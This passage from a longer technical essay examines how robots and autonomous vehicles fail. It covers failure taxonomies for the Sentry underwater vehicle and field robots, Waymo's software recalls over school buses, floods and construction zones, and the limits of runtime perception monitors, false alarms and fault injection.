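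The disagreement over Sentry might arise because the categories overlap, as they do for the stuck weight, because the reports omit a fact that a reader needs, or because a model misreads a sentence. A simple first check would be to give the same model the same report twice. If its answer often changes, much of the disagreement is noise from the labelling method. A better test would be to have several engineers label the reports independently, using the written definitions, and then tabulate which categories they confuse. If most disagreements were between "deviative" and "degradative", the definitions would need revising. If the engineers agreed only after inspecting the vehicle, the reports would be missing necessary information.

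High agreement would not settle the matter either, since two models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

The way the researchers settled the disputed cases has a similar weakness. Zaccaria (2024), writing from an expedition with Sentry, introduces Thierauf as a WHOI research engineer. Thierauf may well know things about the dives that the reports leave out, which should make the final labels more accurate. But he also helped write the definitions, so his ability to apply them is little evidence that an outsider could apply them too.

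The mission outcomes are more reliable than the finer labels. Human reviewers assigned the outcomes, and it is usually obvious whether a crew aborted a dive. Thierauf and Scheutz report that no single cause, whether software, hardware, environment or human error, accounts for a majority. They publish counts for the outcomes but not for the causes or effects, so readers can't check how much relabeling the disputed cases would change the distribution.

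Categories can also be derived from the records themselves. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses language models to explain individual failures and group them into recurring types. The researchers could compare the results with expert-defined categories for robots doing kitchen tasks. They had no large body of expert labels for dashcam videos of car crashes or for robots navigating offices, so they judged whether those groups were coherent and useful for things like collecting better data, which a group can be without matching anyone's definition of malfunction.

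### Ground robots in the early 2000s

Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, at the University of South Florida, faced the same problem two decades earlier with robots for soldiers and rescue workers. Operators controlled many of these robots remotely, so the records are better evidence about mobile machines than about autonomy.

*Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (Carlson and Murphy, 2003) covers 13 robots over two years and reports a mean time between failures of 8 hours, with availability below 50%. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) uses three years of data on 15 robots and reports a mean time between failures of 24 hours, with availability of 54%. By the usual formula for availability, the later figures imply that a robot was out of service for about 20 hours, on average, after each failure. But Carlson and colleagues warn that the times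 varied so widely that the averages do not reliably predict future failures.

Other studies gave figures between 6 and 20 hours. Carlson (2004) says in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* that the figure depends on what counts as a failure. Sentry's figure depends on this in much the same way.

The causes of failure also varied. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies of 15 robot models, including a short study of the rescue work at the World Trade Center. In one study, effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings) caused 50% of failures, while in another the control system caused 54%. An engineer relying on only one of these studies could easily have spent the repair budget on the wrong part.

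Their classification also sorts failures by impact and repairability. A terminal failure ends the robot's current task, while a non-terminal one lets it continue with reduced ability. According to EmbeddedRelated, Carlson defines a field-repairable failure as one that people can repair in favourable conditions with equipment that normally accompanies the robot. In two of the studies, people could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field. In another, 94% of failures suspended the task until the repair was complete.

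The two divisions are independent. A track that comes off stops a robot completely, but a soldier with the right tool may refit it in minutes. Both classifications are fairly easy to make on the spot, because the soldier knows whether the robot stopped and whether the toolkit was enough to fix it. They don't show whether the unit was defective or the design was poor, so someone deciding whether to replace one robot or redesign them all would need more information.

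Comparing the 94% with Sentry's one in eight would be misleading. Most breakdowns that need repair stop the robot, but many departures from a plan don't, so the proportion depends on which events a study records.

### Walking robots in forests

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) uses another unit of counting, the operator intervention. Four-legged ANYmal robots mapped trees in Finland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and a safety operator could take over at any time. Over 16 missions, totalling about 2.8 hours and 4.1 km, there were 67 interventions, or roughly one every two and a half minutes. Three missions had none.

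These numbers depend on how interventions were counted. Operators often gave several commands close together, and some reacted more readily than others, so Mattamala and colleagues grouped all commands within a 10-second window into one intervention. Most interventions required less than 20 seconds or 5 metres of manual driving, and were usually meant to help the robot when its planning software couldn't find a path or wasn't making progress. Operators can't steer Sentry past an obstacle this way when it is several kilometres under water, so the rates for the two machines are not comparable.

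The kinds of trouble are easier to compare. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001) found in *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* that an earlier underwater vehicle's failures rarely involved its autonomy and were typical of complex marine equipment. In the forests, the hardware held up well and navigation was the main difficulty.

In one Finnish mission, the robot sank up to its body in a bog. No part had broken, and Mattamala and colleagues say that such holes could not have been anticipated with laser or camera sensing, so this looks like a functional insufficiency. The robot also lost its ability to walk until people got it out, which makes it a failure in the working sense, and the effect on the mission was abortive. All three labels can apply because the first describes the cause, the second the robot's function and the third the effect on the mission.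 Someone filling in a log with a single box for "type of failure" would have to choose between them.

### Events and causes missing from the records

All of these studies depend on someone noticing a problem. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026) describes a small humanoid robot that answered questions at a university help desk in 2019. A rare software defect would freeze its conversation while its arms kept moving, until someone reset it by hand. This once happened while the robot was unsupervised for several hours, and the person responsible for it returned to find its joints overheating.

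Nobody knew when the trouble had started, so nobody could say how long the robot had worked before it or how long the freeze had lasted. Without those times, one can't calculate a failure rate or judge the event by its duration. (The robot went back to work without a software repair, because taking it out of service would have cost more than another freeze.)

Harm without an immediate symptom is even easier to miss. A degradative effect is by definition not noticeable during operation, so some of Sentry's 253 dives without issues may have worn out a part that failed later. A hospital nurse is unlikely to report a delivery robot that docks at the second attempt, because the delay inconveniences nobody. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends that teams plan from the outset to log docking misses, network drops, clock drift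 and recovery times. If the log also counts successful dockings, an operator can calculate each robot's miss rate and identify one that misses, for example, 8 times in 100.

The number of uneventful hours matters for the same reason. Sentry's reports include it, and driverless-car makers' disengagement reports give mileage, a comparable figure, but the public collections of software agents' incidents have no equivalent.

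Causes can remain unclear even when the event is obvious. Thierauf and Scheutz give the example of a sensor that repeatedly stops in the middle of a dive. Because it stops at depth, water pressure seems a likely cause, but someone may have configured the sensor to switch off after a certain time. The dive report would look the same in both cases. An engineer with access to the sensor could leave it running on a bench for as long as a dive. If it switched off there too, depth could not be the explanation, and the engineer would need to change a setting rather than replace the housing.

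## Is a shortcoming shared by a whole fleet a failure?

In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled 3,067 cars and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. The cars all ran the same software, so any of them could have done the same thing in the same situation, and none was a bad example of its model. Similarly, none of the hospital's robots can detect a glass door. Four more recalls followed in 2026, all for behaviour that came from shared software. Waymo owns the cars and updates them remotely, so a recall doesn't mean that the cars were taken to a garage.

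### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. According to NHTSA, the road safety regulator, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where it couldn't see the lights or the stop sign, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

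The recall concerned a different problem. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, attributes the problem to a software release of 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The car's sensors were working fully, and Waymo reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo gave every car new software that no longer prioritizes keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped for it.

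Incidents continued after that, and by 1 December Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, Texas, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The school district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children got on and off buses, but Waymo had refused.

At least one later incident had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

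In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the remedy was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The fact that most of the incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The August release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished the update, and roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query. If the reports cover that whole period, the fix could have cut weekly incidents by 70% and more incidents would still have occurred after it than before. But a fix that left 30% of the incidents would be unlikely to satisfy a school district.

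### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars, again with an estimated defect rate of 100%. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

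The next recall came in June and covered 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

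Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. This pattern fits a problem in shared software, because an arrangement of signs or cones that one car mishandles can cause the same trouble for every car that follows until somebody intervenes. Worn parts would be unlikely to produce this pattern, since they go wrong one car at a time.

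The June repair did not end the incursions. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's operating permit, banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the DMV will reconsider. The company also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

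Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car enthusiast site's summary of the filings, gives 4,488 vehicles for each. Recall 26E086 concerns closed freeway lanes. Eight incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The interim remedy is to keep the vehicles off freeways, and Waymo was still working on the final one. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, according to Waymo, none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury.

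The other recall, 26E087, does involve a crash. On 8 May a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had recognised the signal, but apparently did not keep following it once the officer was out of view. Waymo began sending out new software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

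### Restricting a vehicle and repairing it

After the San Antonio flood, Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the conditions in which its cars operated. This made them less likely to encounter deep water but did not change what they would do if they did, so the shortcoming remained.

Suppose a fleet meets 100 flooded lanes a year and drives into 50 of them. A restriction that keeps the cars away from nine floods in ten would reduce the 50 to 5, and so would a repair that made the cars stop at 95 of the 100. An operator who looked only at the yearly total could not tell which remedy the fleet had received. But if an unforecast storm put 20 flooded lanes in the cars' way, the restricted fleet would drive into about 10 of them and the repaired fleet into about 1.

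NHTSA also distinguishes an interim restriction from a remedy. In its letter about the flood recall, it noted that all the cars had received the interim restriction, but it still marked the filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required Waymo to submit an amended report describing a remedy.

A restriction works only as well as someone can predict where or when trouble will arise. A ban on freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, and planned roadworks can be added to it, but nobody can map in advance where a police officer will decide to slow traffic. CBS News reports that Waymo paused all service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the weather rules had not kept all of them away from water.

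School buses fall somewhere in between. They could be on almost any street, but they run at known hours, so the restriction the Austin school district requested was workable. It would also have reduced Waymo's service every school day. The company kept driving and relied on its repair.

A repair lets the cars keep working in the same places, and with shared software it can reach thousands of them within two weeks. A new mistake can spread just as fast, as the August release did. The repair must also address the real cause, because new software that ranks the car's priorities correctly will not help when a remote assistant gives the car the wrong answer.

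### One case under five views

The five ways of classifying trouble give different verdicts on the cars that stopped for school buses in autumn 2025 and then drove on.

| View | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that goes wrong is a failure (Smith) | Failure | The car had to stay where it was and did not |
| Malfunction and failure differ in duration (IFAC) | Malfunction, if anything | The cars went wrong only in certain encounters and kept their ability to drive |
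| Dysfunction is a unit falling short of its type (Floridi and colleagues) | No dysfunction | Every recalled car had the same software |
| A machine can be unsafe with nothing broken (ISO 21448) | Functional insufficiency | The sensors worked, but the software ranked two aims wrongly |
| Agents need categories for conduct (Pan and colleagues) | Conduct failure | The car did something it had no authority to do |

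Smith's verdict is the easiest to defend because his test compares a machine with a requirement, regardless of how many other machines break it. The verdict does depend on Waymo having required its cars to obey the traffic law, but the company could hardly claim that they were free to ignore a law that binds every other driver.

Narrower definitions of failure require the loss of an ability. Waymo says the problem appeared only with the August release, so the cars arguably lost an ability with that release and regained it in November. That would make the episode a failure in the narrow sense too, at least for the situations in which the cars drove on. The flood recall is different because it covers software going back to March 2022. If the cars had never been able to respond properly to deep water on a fast road, they had no such ability to lose. Two similar recalls, each with a defect rate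 of 100%, would then be classified differently under a definition that many engineers use.

The control engineers' verdict is less certain. The cause was in the software the whole time, as it was with the hospital robot that occasionally froze. The problem looks intermittent to a bystander because the car stays stopped for one bus and drives past another.

Whether the cars were dysfunctional depends on which cars they are compared with. The cars would look worse than those running the July software, but Floridi and colleagues can treat each release as a different type. They could then call the August release a type that misfunctions, since a version without the harmful side effect had existed.

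ISO's category fits most of what Waymo disclosed. The triggering condition was a stopped school bus that, according to the software, the car was obstructing. But an outsider cannot rule out an ordinary programming mistake in the new prediction method. That would be a fault, which would put the case under the older standard, ISO 26262. Waymo left the line for the cause blank on the recall form, but its description of the defect, in which one intended feature overrode another, suggests an insufficiency of specification.

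The conduct view works well here because a traffic law limits what a driver may do, however smoothly the car performs. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is consistent with this view, since it covers the system's ability to follow traffic safety laws as well as its performance around buses. The verdict changes for the January 2026 incident. That car stopped and, under uncertainty, referred the question to a human assistant, which Pan and colleagues count as reliable behaviour. It then did what the answer implied it could do. The failure was in the arrangement between the car, the assistant and the company that set up their work, even though the visible result was the same as in the autumn, with a Waymo driving past the stop arm.

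A shortcoming can therefore be a failure even when every unit shares it, but a fault in one particular car cannot explain it. None of the views implies that a single car should be repaired, and they are most useful for deciding which part of the design or the organisation has to change.

### What US law means by a safety defect

A recall does not settle whether a shared shortcoming is a failure, even though Waymo itself told the government that its cars had a defect, because the legal term has a different purpose. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 defines "defect" to include any defect in the performance, construction, components or materials of a vehicle or its equipment. That definition is nearly circular, so the legal test depends mainly on whether the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. A manufacturer that decides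 in good faith that its product has such a defect must notify NHTSA and provide a free remedy.

A federal appeals court partly defined "defect" in 1975, in a case about wheels on General Motors trucks. It held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from misuse that the maker could foresee but excluding those from ordinary age and wear. The government can prove a defect from the record of failures on the road, without identifying what went wrong in the metal or the design.

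That is sensible for a safety regulator, which would otherwise have to wait for an engineering inquiry while people were getting hurt. It also means the law groups together problems that engineers keep apart. One of NHTSA's open investigations concerns battery packs with loose hardware inside. The manufacturer, Cummins, first recalled 19 packs and then raised the number to 107 over five months. Only some units have a defect like that, and the maker has to work out which ones. Waymo only had to look up which cars could drive themselves and what software they ran. Both problems are defects in law, but only the loose hardware could make one pack dysfunctional compared with the others.

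The official label for a component can mislead. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging Waymo's June recall, lists the problem under "electrical system", so an engineer who read only that label might look for a bad connection.

The figure of 100% means that every recalled car had the software. It doesn't measure how often the software went wrong. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to the school bus defect. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about 2 million miles a week, which works out at one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most miles don't include a stopped school bus, so the useful figure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. Waymo's filing doesn't give the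 number of stopped buses the cars met.

The decision to recall also involves more than engineering. Before Waymo's Safety Board decided on the December recall, it reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That rate helps in judging whether a risk is unreasonable, but not in determining whether the software contained a coding mistake or followed a bad specification. Waymo calls its November recalls voluntary and "standard steps", according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. "Voluntary" means that Waymo acted without an order from NHTSA, but once it had decided that a safety defect existed, the law required it to report and fix the defect.

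### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo answers its critics mainly with its overall record. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that it has 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes. A year earlier, Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians.

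NPR says that analyses by the technology news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also put many more cars on the road. Journalists did these analyses, which were not peer-reviewed, and the Times compared Waymo only with its own past record. A fair comparison with human drivers also has to match the roads, hours and weather, because a taxi that stays off freeways and out of storms avoids some of the dangers other drivers face.

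Even if Waymo's percentages are exactly right, they don't measure the behavior that led to the recalls. A car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury figures. So Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on average and still be worse around school buses. Testing this would require comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they encounter one. On the street in Austin where the remote assistant answered "No", the other drivers also did poorly.

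Averages also don't show how errors cluster. If 1,000 people each make a different mistake, their accidents are spread over many places and days, and last year's rate is a fair guide to next year's. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake on the day a new situation appears, and their past driving may show no sign of it. Before April 2026, an analyst could have studied Waymo's whole crash record without learning how its cars would respond to a closed ramp in Phoenix.

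## Can a machine detect that it is going wrong?

Recalls, dive reports and nurses' complaints all come after the event. A machine that could detect a problem while running could slow down, stop or call for help earlier. How often a machine can detect a problem probably depends on the kind of problem. One hypothesis is that a loss of function is usually obvious and a malfunction produces inconsistent signals, but a functional insufficiency often produces no signal at all, because the software gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

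The hospital's four robots fit this fairly well. A burnt-out motor controller stops sending messages, so a watchdog (a timer that raises an alarm when an expected message doesn't arrive) detects the loss within a fraction of a second. The scanner that drops out leaves gaps in its data. The scanner facing a glass door sends a complete, steady picture of an empty corridor. The robot that keeps missing its dock can count its misses, but the count means little until somebody compares it with those of the rest of the fleet.

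The hypothesis has exceptions in both directions. A frozen camera may keep sending its last picture at the normal rate, and a watchdog that checks only for messages will not detect the fault. The robot can detect its error at the glass door if it also has an ultrasonic sensor, because the two sensors' readings will conflict. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on what the machine can check its results against.

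### Monitors for learned perception

A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm or triggers a fallback when it detects a problem. For a motor, it can compare the measured speed with a predicted speed. Perception is harder to check. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that the ground truth, such as whether an object is really there, is not available while the machine is running. If a robot's neural network misses a glass door in a camera image, the monitor has no correct answer to compare with, so engineers have to rely on indirect evidence.

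Some monitors check whether the input resembles the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. It measures each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the picture is) and amount of edges, and rejects the picture if any value is more extreme than in nearly all the training pictures. A separate monitor of operating conditions uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it is on the kind of approach the system was built for. An aircraft can be on a normal approach and still supply an unfamiliar picture, for instance in fog.

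Engineers can also estimate how uncertain the network is. The network's own confidence score requires no extra computation, but networks often give high scores to wrong answers. Software agents' reports of their own confidence can have the same weakness. Engineers can instead train several networks and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Dario and colleagues record the range of certain values inside a single network when its detections are correct, and reject a later detection if its values fall outside that range.

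If a machine has several sensors, a monitor can check whether they agree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) organises such checks in a diagnostic graph, which links each check to the components whose faults could make it fail. Algorithms then infer the likely fault from the failed checks.

Results should also be plausible over time. A door that appears in one frame, vanishes in the next and then comes back suggests a perception error. Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), applies the same test to movement. A learned robot controller plans a short stretch of movement at a time, and Sentinel checks whether successive plans are consistent. A robot that steadily reaches for the wrong shelf would pass this test, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about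 images) to check from video whether the task is progressing.

Most of these monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026), like the earlier robot monitor *SAFE* (2025), uses conformal prediction. Engineers record the monitor's scores on successful runs and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of such runs, say 5%, would cross it. This requires no failed runs, but the 5% holds only if later runs resemble the recorded ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make failure detectors more reliable under changed conditions by training and calibrating them on deliberately altered examples.

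### Results on recent benchmarks

Three experiments from 2026 give an idea of how well current monitors perform. Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, ran Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator and trained a monitor to predict from the software's internal messages whether the car would crash within three seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path, using 91 safe paths and 9 unsafe ones. The table gives results for the weaker versions of this check, which describe positions relative to the car. Some of the table's percentages are calculated from the published figures.

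| Monitor | Test | Bad cases flagged | Good cases wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario and colleagues, three monitors together | Runway pictures | 48% | 39% | 24% |
| Cheng and colleagues, loose threshold | Highway frames | 49% | 7.0% | 22% |
| Cheng and colleagues, strict threshold | Highway frames | 25% | 1.9% | 35% |
| Cheng and colleagues, loose threshold | Junction frames | 65% | 4.8% | 71% |
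| *Drive the Thoughts*, weaker versions | Planned paths | 56–67% | 31–48% | 10–18% |

On the runway pictures, the three monitors together did only slightly better than rejecting pictures at random. Without monitors, the network makes a mistake on 20.2% of the pictures. With all three, mistakes that get through make up 10.5% of all pictures, but the monitors reject 41% of the pictures, and the network is still wrong on about 18% of those they accept. Rejecting the same number at random would have let through mistakes on 12.0% of all pictures, only 1.5 percentage points more than with the monitors.

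That comparison is a little unfair to the check on operating conditions, which is supposed to reject unsuitable approaches even when the network happens to get them right. Of the monitors used alone, the monitor of internal values did best, since 38% of the pictures it rejected contained mistakes. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like theirs still reject too much to be used in safety-critical systems.

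Cheng and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate data, aiming to flag 5% or 1% of safe frames. On the highway test, they flagged 7.0% and 1.9%. The junction result looks much better partly because danger was more common there: 15.3% of frames came shortly before a crash, compared with 3.8% on the highway. The researchers then used the monitor's errors to choose new simulated drives and retrained it on them. At the looser threshold, the retrained monitor caught 56% of dangerous highway frames, up from 49%. It caught 31% of the dangerous frames the first version had missed.

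*BATON* (2026) uses data from real roads to test how well models predict switches between human and automated driving up to three seconds ahead. When limited to one false alarm per hour, the best models predicted only 2% to 28% of switches, depending on the task.

A network can also get a good benchmark score while missing objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows that two widely used scores for detecting unfamiliar objects are calculated only from the objects that the network has drawn a box around. A network could therefore get an excellent score on pictures full of glass doors without marking any of the doors.

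### Rare faults and frequent false alarms

These tests contain far more trouble than most machines meet in service. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad frames and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one frame in 10,000 is bad. A million frames then include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. In general,

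share of alarms that are right = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of frames that are bad.

At 10 frames a second, this monitor would raise about 360 false alarms an hour, and a robot that stopped for each one would hardly move. Catching every bad frame would barely help, because only 1% of its alarms would then be correct. For half its alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag at most about one good frame in 10,500. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the robot responds, and is very small if it only saves a recording.

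Combining frames can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the errors are independent. If they are, and bad frames come in long runs, then reacting only to three alarms in a row, as with the robot's speed sensor, would make nearly 99% of this monitor's alarms correct.

But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so false alarms tend to repeat. If a false alarm had a 90% chance of repeating from one frame to the next, only about 1% of the alarms would be right.

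False alarms in the highway test tended to repeat from one frame to the next. The test had 75 simulated drives, 25 of which ended in a crash. At the loose threshold, the monitor sounded at least once in all 25 crash drives, but also in 42 of the 50 drives without a crash. Requiring an alarm in three frames in a row reduced the number of drives with false alarms only from 42 to 39. At the strict threshold, the same rule reduced that number from 30 to 19, but also cut the number of crashes caught from 21 to 16. Three frames span only about a tenth of a second in this test, so the scene has little time to change.

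*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a longer memory. Its detector builds on the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which in its classical form updates a running total at each step:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(g(xₜ) / f(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the latest prediction error, f(xₜ) is how likely such an error is in normal operation, and g(xₜ) is how likely it is after something has changed. The total grows while the errors fit the changed condition better than normal operation, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Detection took 8.2 steps when the detector had an exact description of the changed condition and 12.4 steps when it had no description, while the false-alarm rate stayed stable.

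Combining frames cannot reveal an object that the sensor misses in every frame. If the robot's scanner cannot detect glass, a corridor blocked by glass will look clear even after a hundred frames.

### Fault injection

Faults can be too rare to wait for, so engineers use fault injection: they introduce faults deliberately and see whether the machine detects them. On the hospital robot, they could unplug the scanner, delay its messages by half a second or replace a measured distance with a wrong one, then check whether an alarm sounds and the robot stops.

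*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), an influential early experiment, showed how much the choice of fault matters when testing driving software. The researchers tested software from Nvidia and Baidu in simulation. They measured a car's safety margin as the distance it can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. They used a statistical model of the driving software to predict which faults would reduce a positive margin to zero or less.

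Timing was crucial. In one scenario, another car changes lanes and cuts the margin from 20 metres to 2. At that moment the injector raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. The same increase before the lane change would have left far more room to recover.

The model took less than four hours to pick out 561 faults from a list of 98,400, whereas simulating the whole list would have taken 615 days. The researchers injected all 561, and 460 caused hazards, all within 68 of the 7,200 scenes. Over several weeks, 5,000 random injections caused none. Jha and colleagues explain that the software recalculates its commands many times a second and smooths them, so a momentary error usually disappears before it can affect the car. Most scenes also leave enough room for a mistake.

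The random and guided tests probably did not inject the same kinds of fault, though. If the 5,000 random injections had come from the same list, about 23 should have hit one of the 460 hazardous faults, and the chance of hitting none would have been less than one in a billion. The random tests included flips of single bits in a processor, which are often milder than setting a whole output to its minimum or maximum. Guidance clearly saved a lot of time, but some of the difference in results must come from the kind of fault.

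A watchdog can detect hangs and crashes, which occurred in 7.35% of the random fault injections. In 1.93% of the single-bit injections, data was silently corrupted and the car received wrong commands, although it recovered every time. For this kind of fault, hangs and crashes were nearly four times as common as silent errors that reached the controls.

Newer experiments inject a wider range of faults. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) runs 100 scenarios in Apollo for each sensor fault and also tests a real vehicle. It compares guided and random search on the same type of fault with the same number of attempts, which makes the comparison fairer. *FaultGene* (2026) connects real computing hardware to a simulated road, then delays sensor data, shifts the sensors' recorded positions and flips bits in the processors.

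Other fault-injection studies target software that uses language models. *Alpha* (2026) injects faults into robot arms that follow a language model's plans. The performance gap between these planners and conventional software arose at the step where programs convert the plan into structured data and check its format. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) injects 23 faults into an application with six components and measures how long each takes to detect. In one, the experimenters silently replace the model that encodes text for searching. The application keeps running, so a watchdog would not detect the fault.

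All of these tests cover only the faults somebody thought to inject. An engineer can make a network "miss" a glass door to learn how the rest of the robot responds, but this doesn't measure how often the network misses real glass doors.

### Monitoring the running program

Software can also be checked at a much lower level, by watching how the processor executes it. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (Katz, Timperley and Le Goues, 2022) describes a tool that adds measuring code to a program as it runs and records 26 simple quantities, such as how many instructions the program has executed and how often it has written to memory.

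Such counts might reveal an error before it becomes a failure. In the researchers' example, the code for one drone command writes outside its assigned memory. Nothing visible happens until a different command reads the overwritten memory, but the unusual writes have already occurred by then.

Katz and colleagues made many copies of ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot program, each altered in one place in the code. They collected 1,778 simulated runs, of which 120 went wrong, and trained a classifier on counts from those runs. It caught 90% of the bad runs, and 99% of its alarms were right. However, the researchers had duplicated bad runs until they made up half the data. At the same error rates, about 88% of alarms would be right with the original mix of runs, and only about 9% if one run in 1,000 were bad.

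Those figures also come from completed runs, after it is too late to stop the drone. Katz and colleagues tried to detect bad runs earlier by checking about every 11 seconds. Their best F-score, which combines the share of bad runs caught with the share of alarms that are right, was about 0.5, lower than the 0.67 they would have scored by flagging every run. They suspect that measuring after a fixed number of instructions removed the most informative differences between runs.

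For now, the method looks more useful to developers than to a drone in flight. A classifier trained on one release of ArduPilot caught 82% of bad runs in the next, so it could help find mistakes introduced by an update. The tool made an ordinary Linux command take 186 times as long, but it didn't measurably slow ArduPilot down. Robot software spends much of its time waiting, which leaves room for the extra work. The method is unlikely to detect a functional insufficiency, though, because a program that fails to detect a glass door may execute the same instructions as it normally does.

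### Shared blind spots and independent monitors

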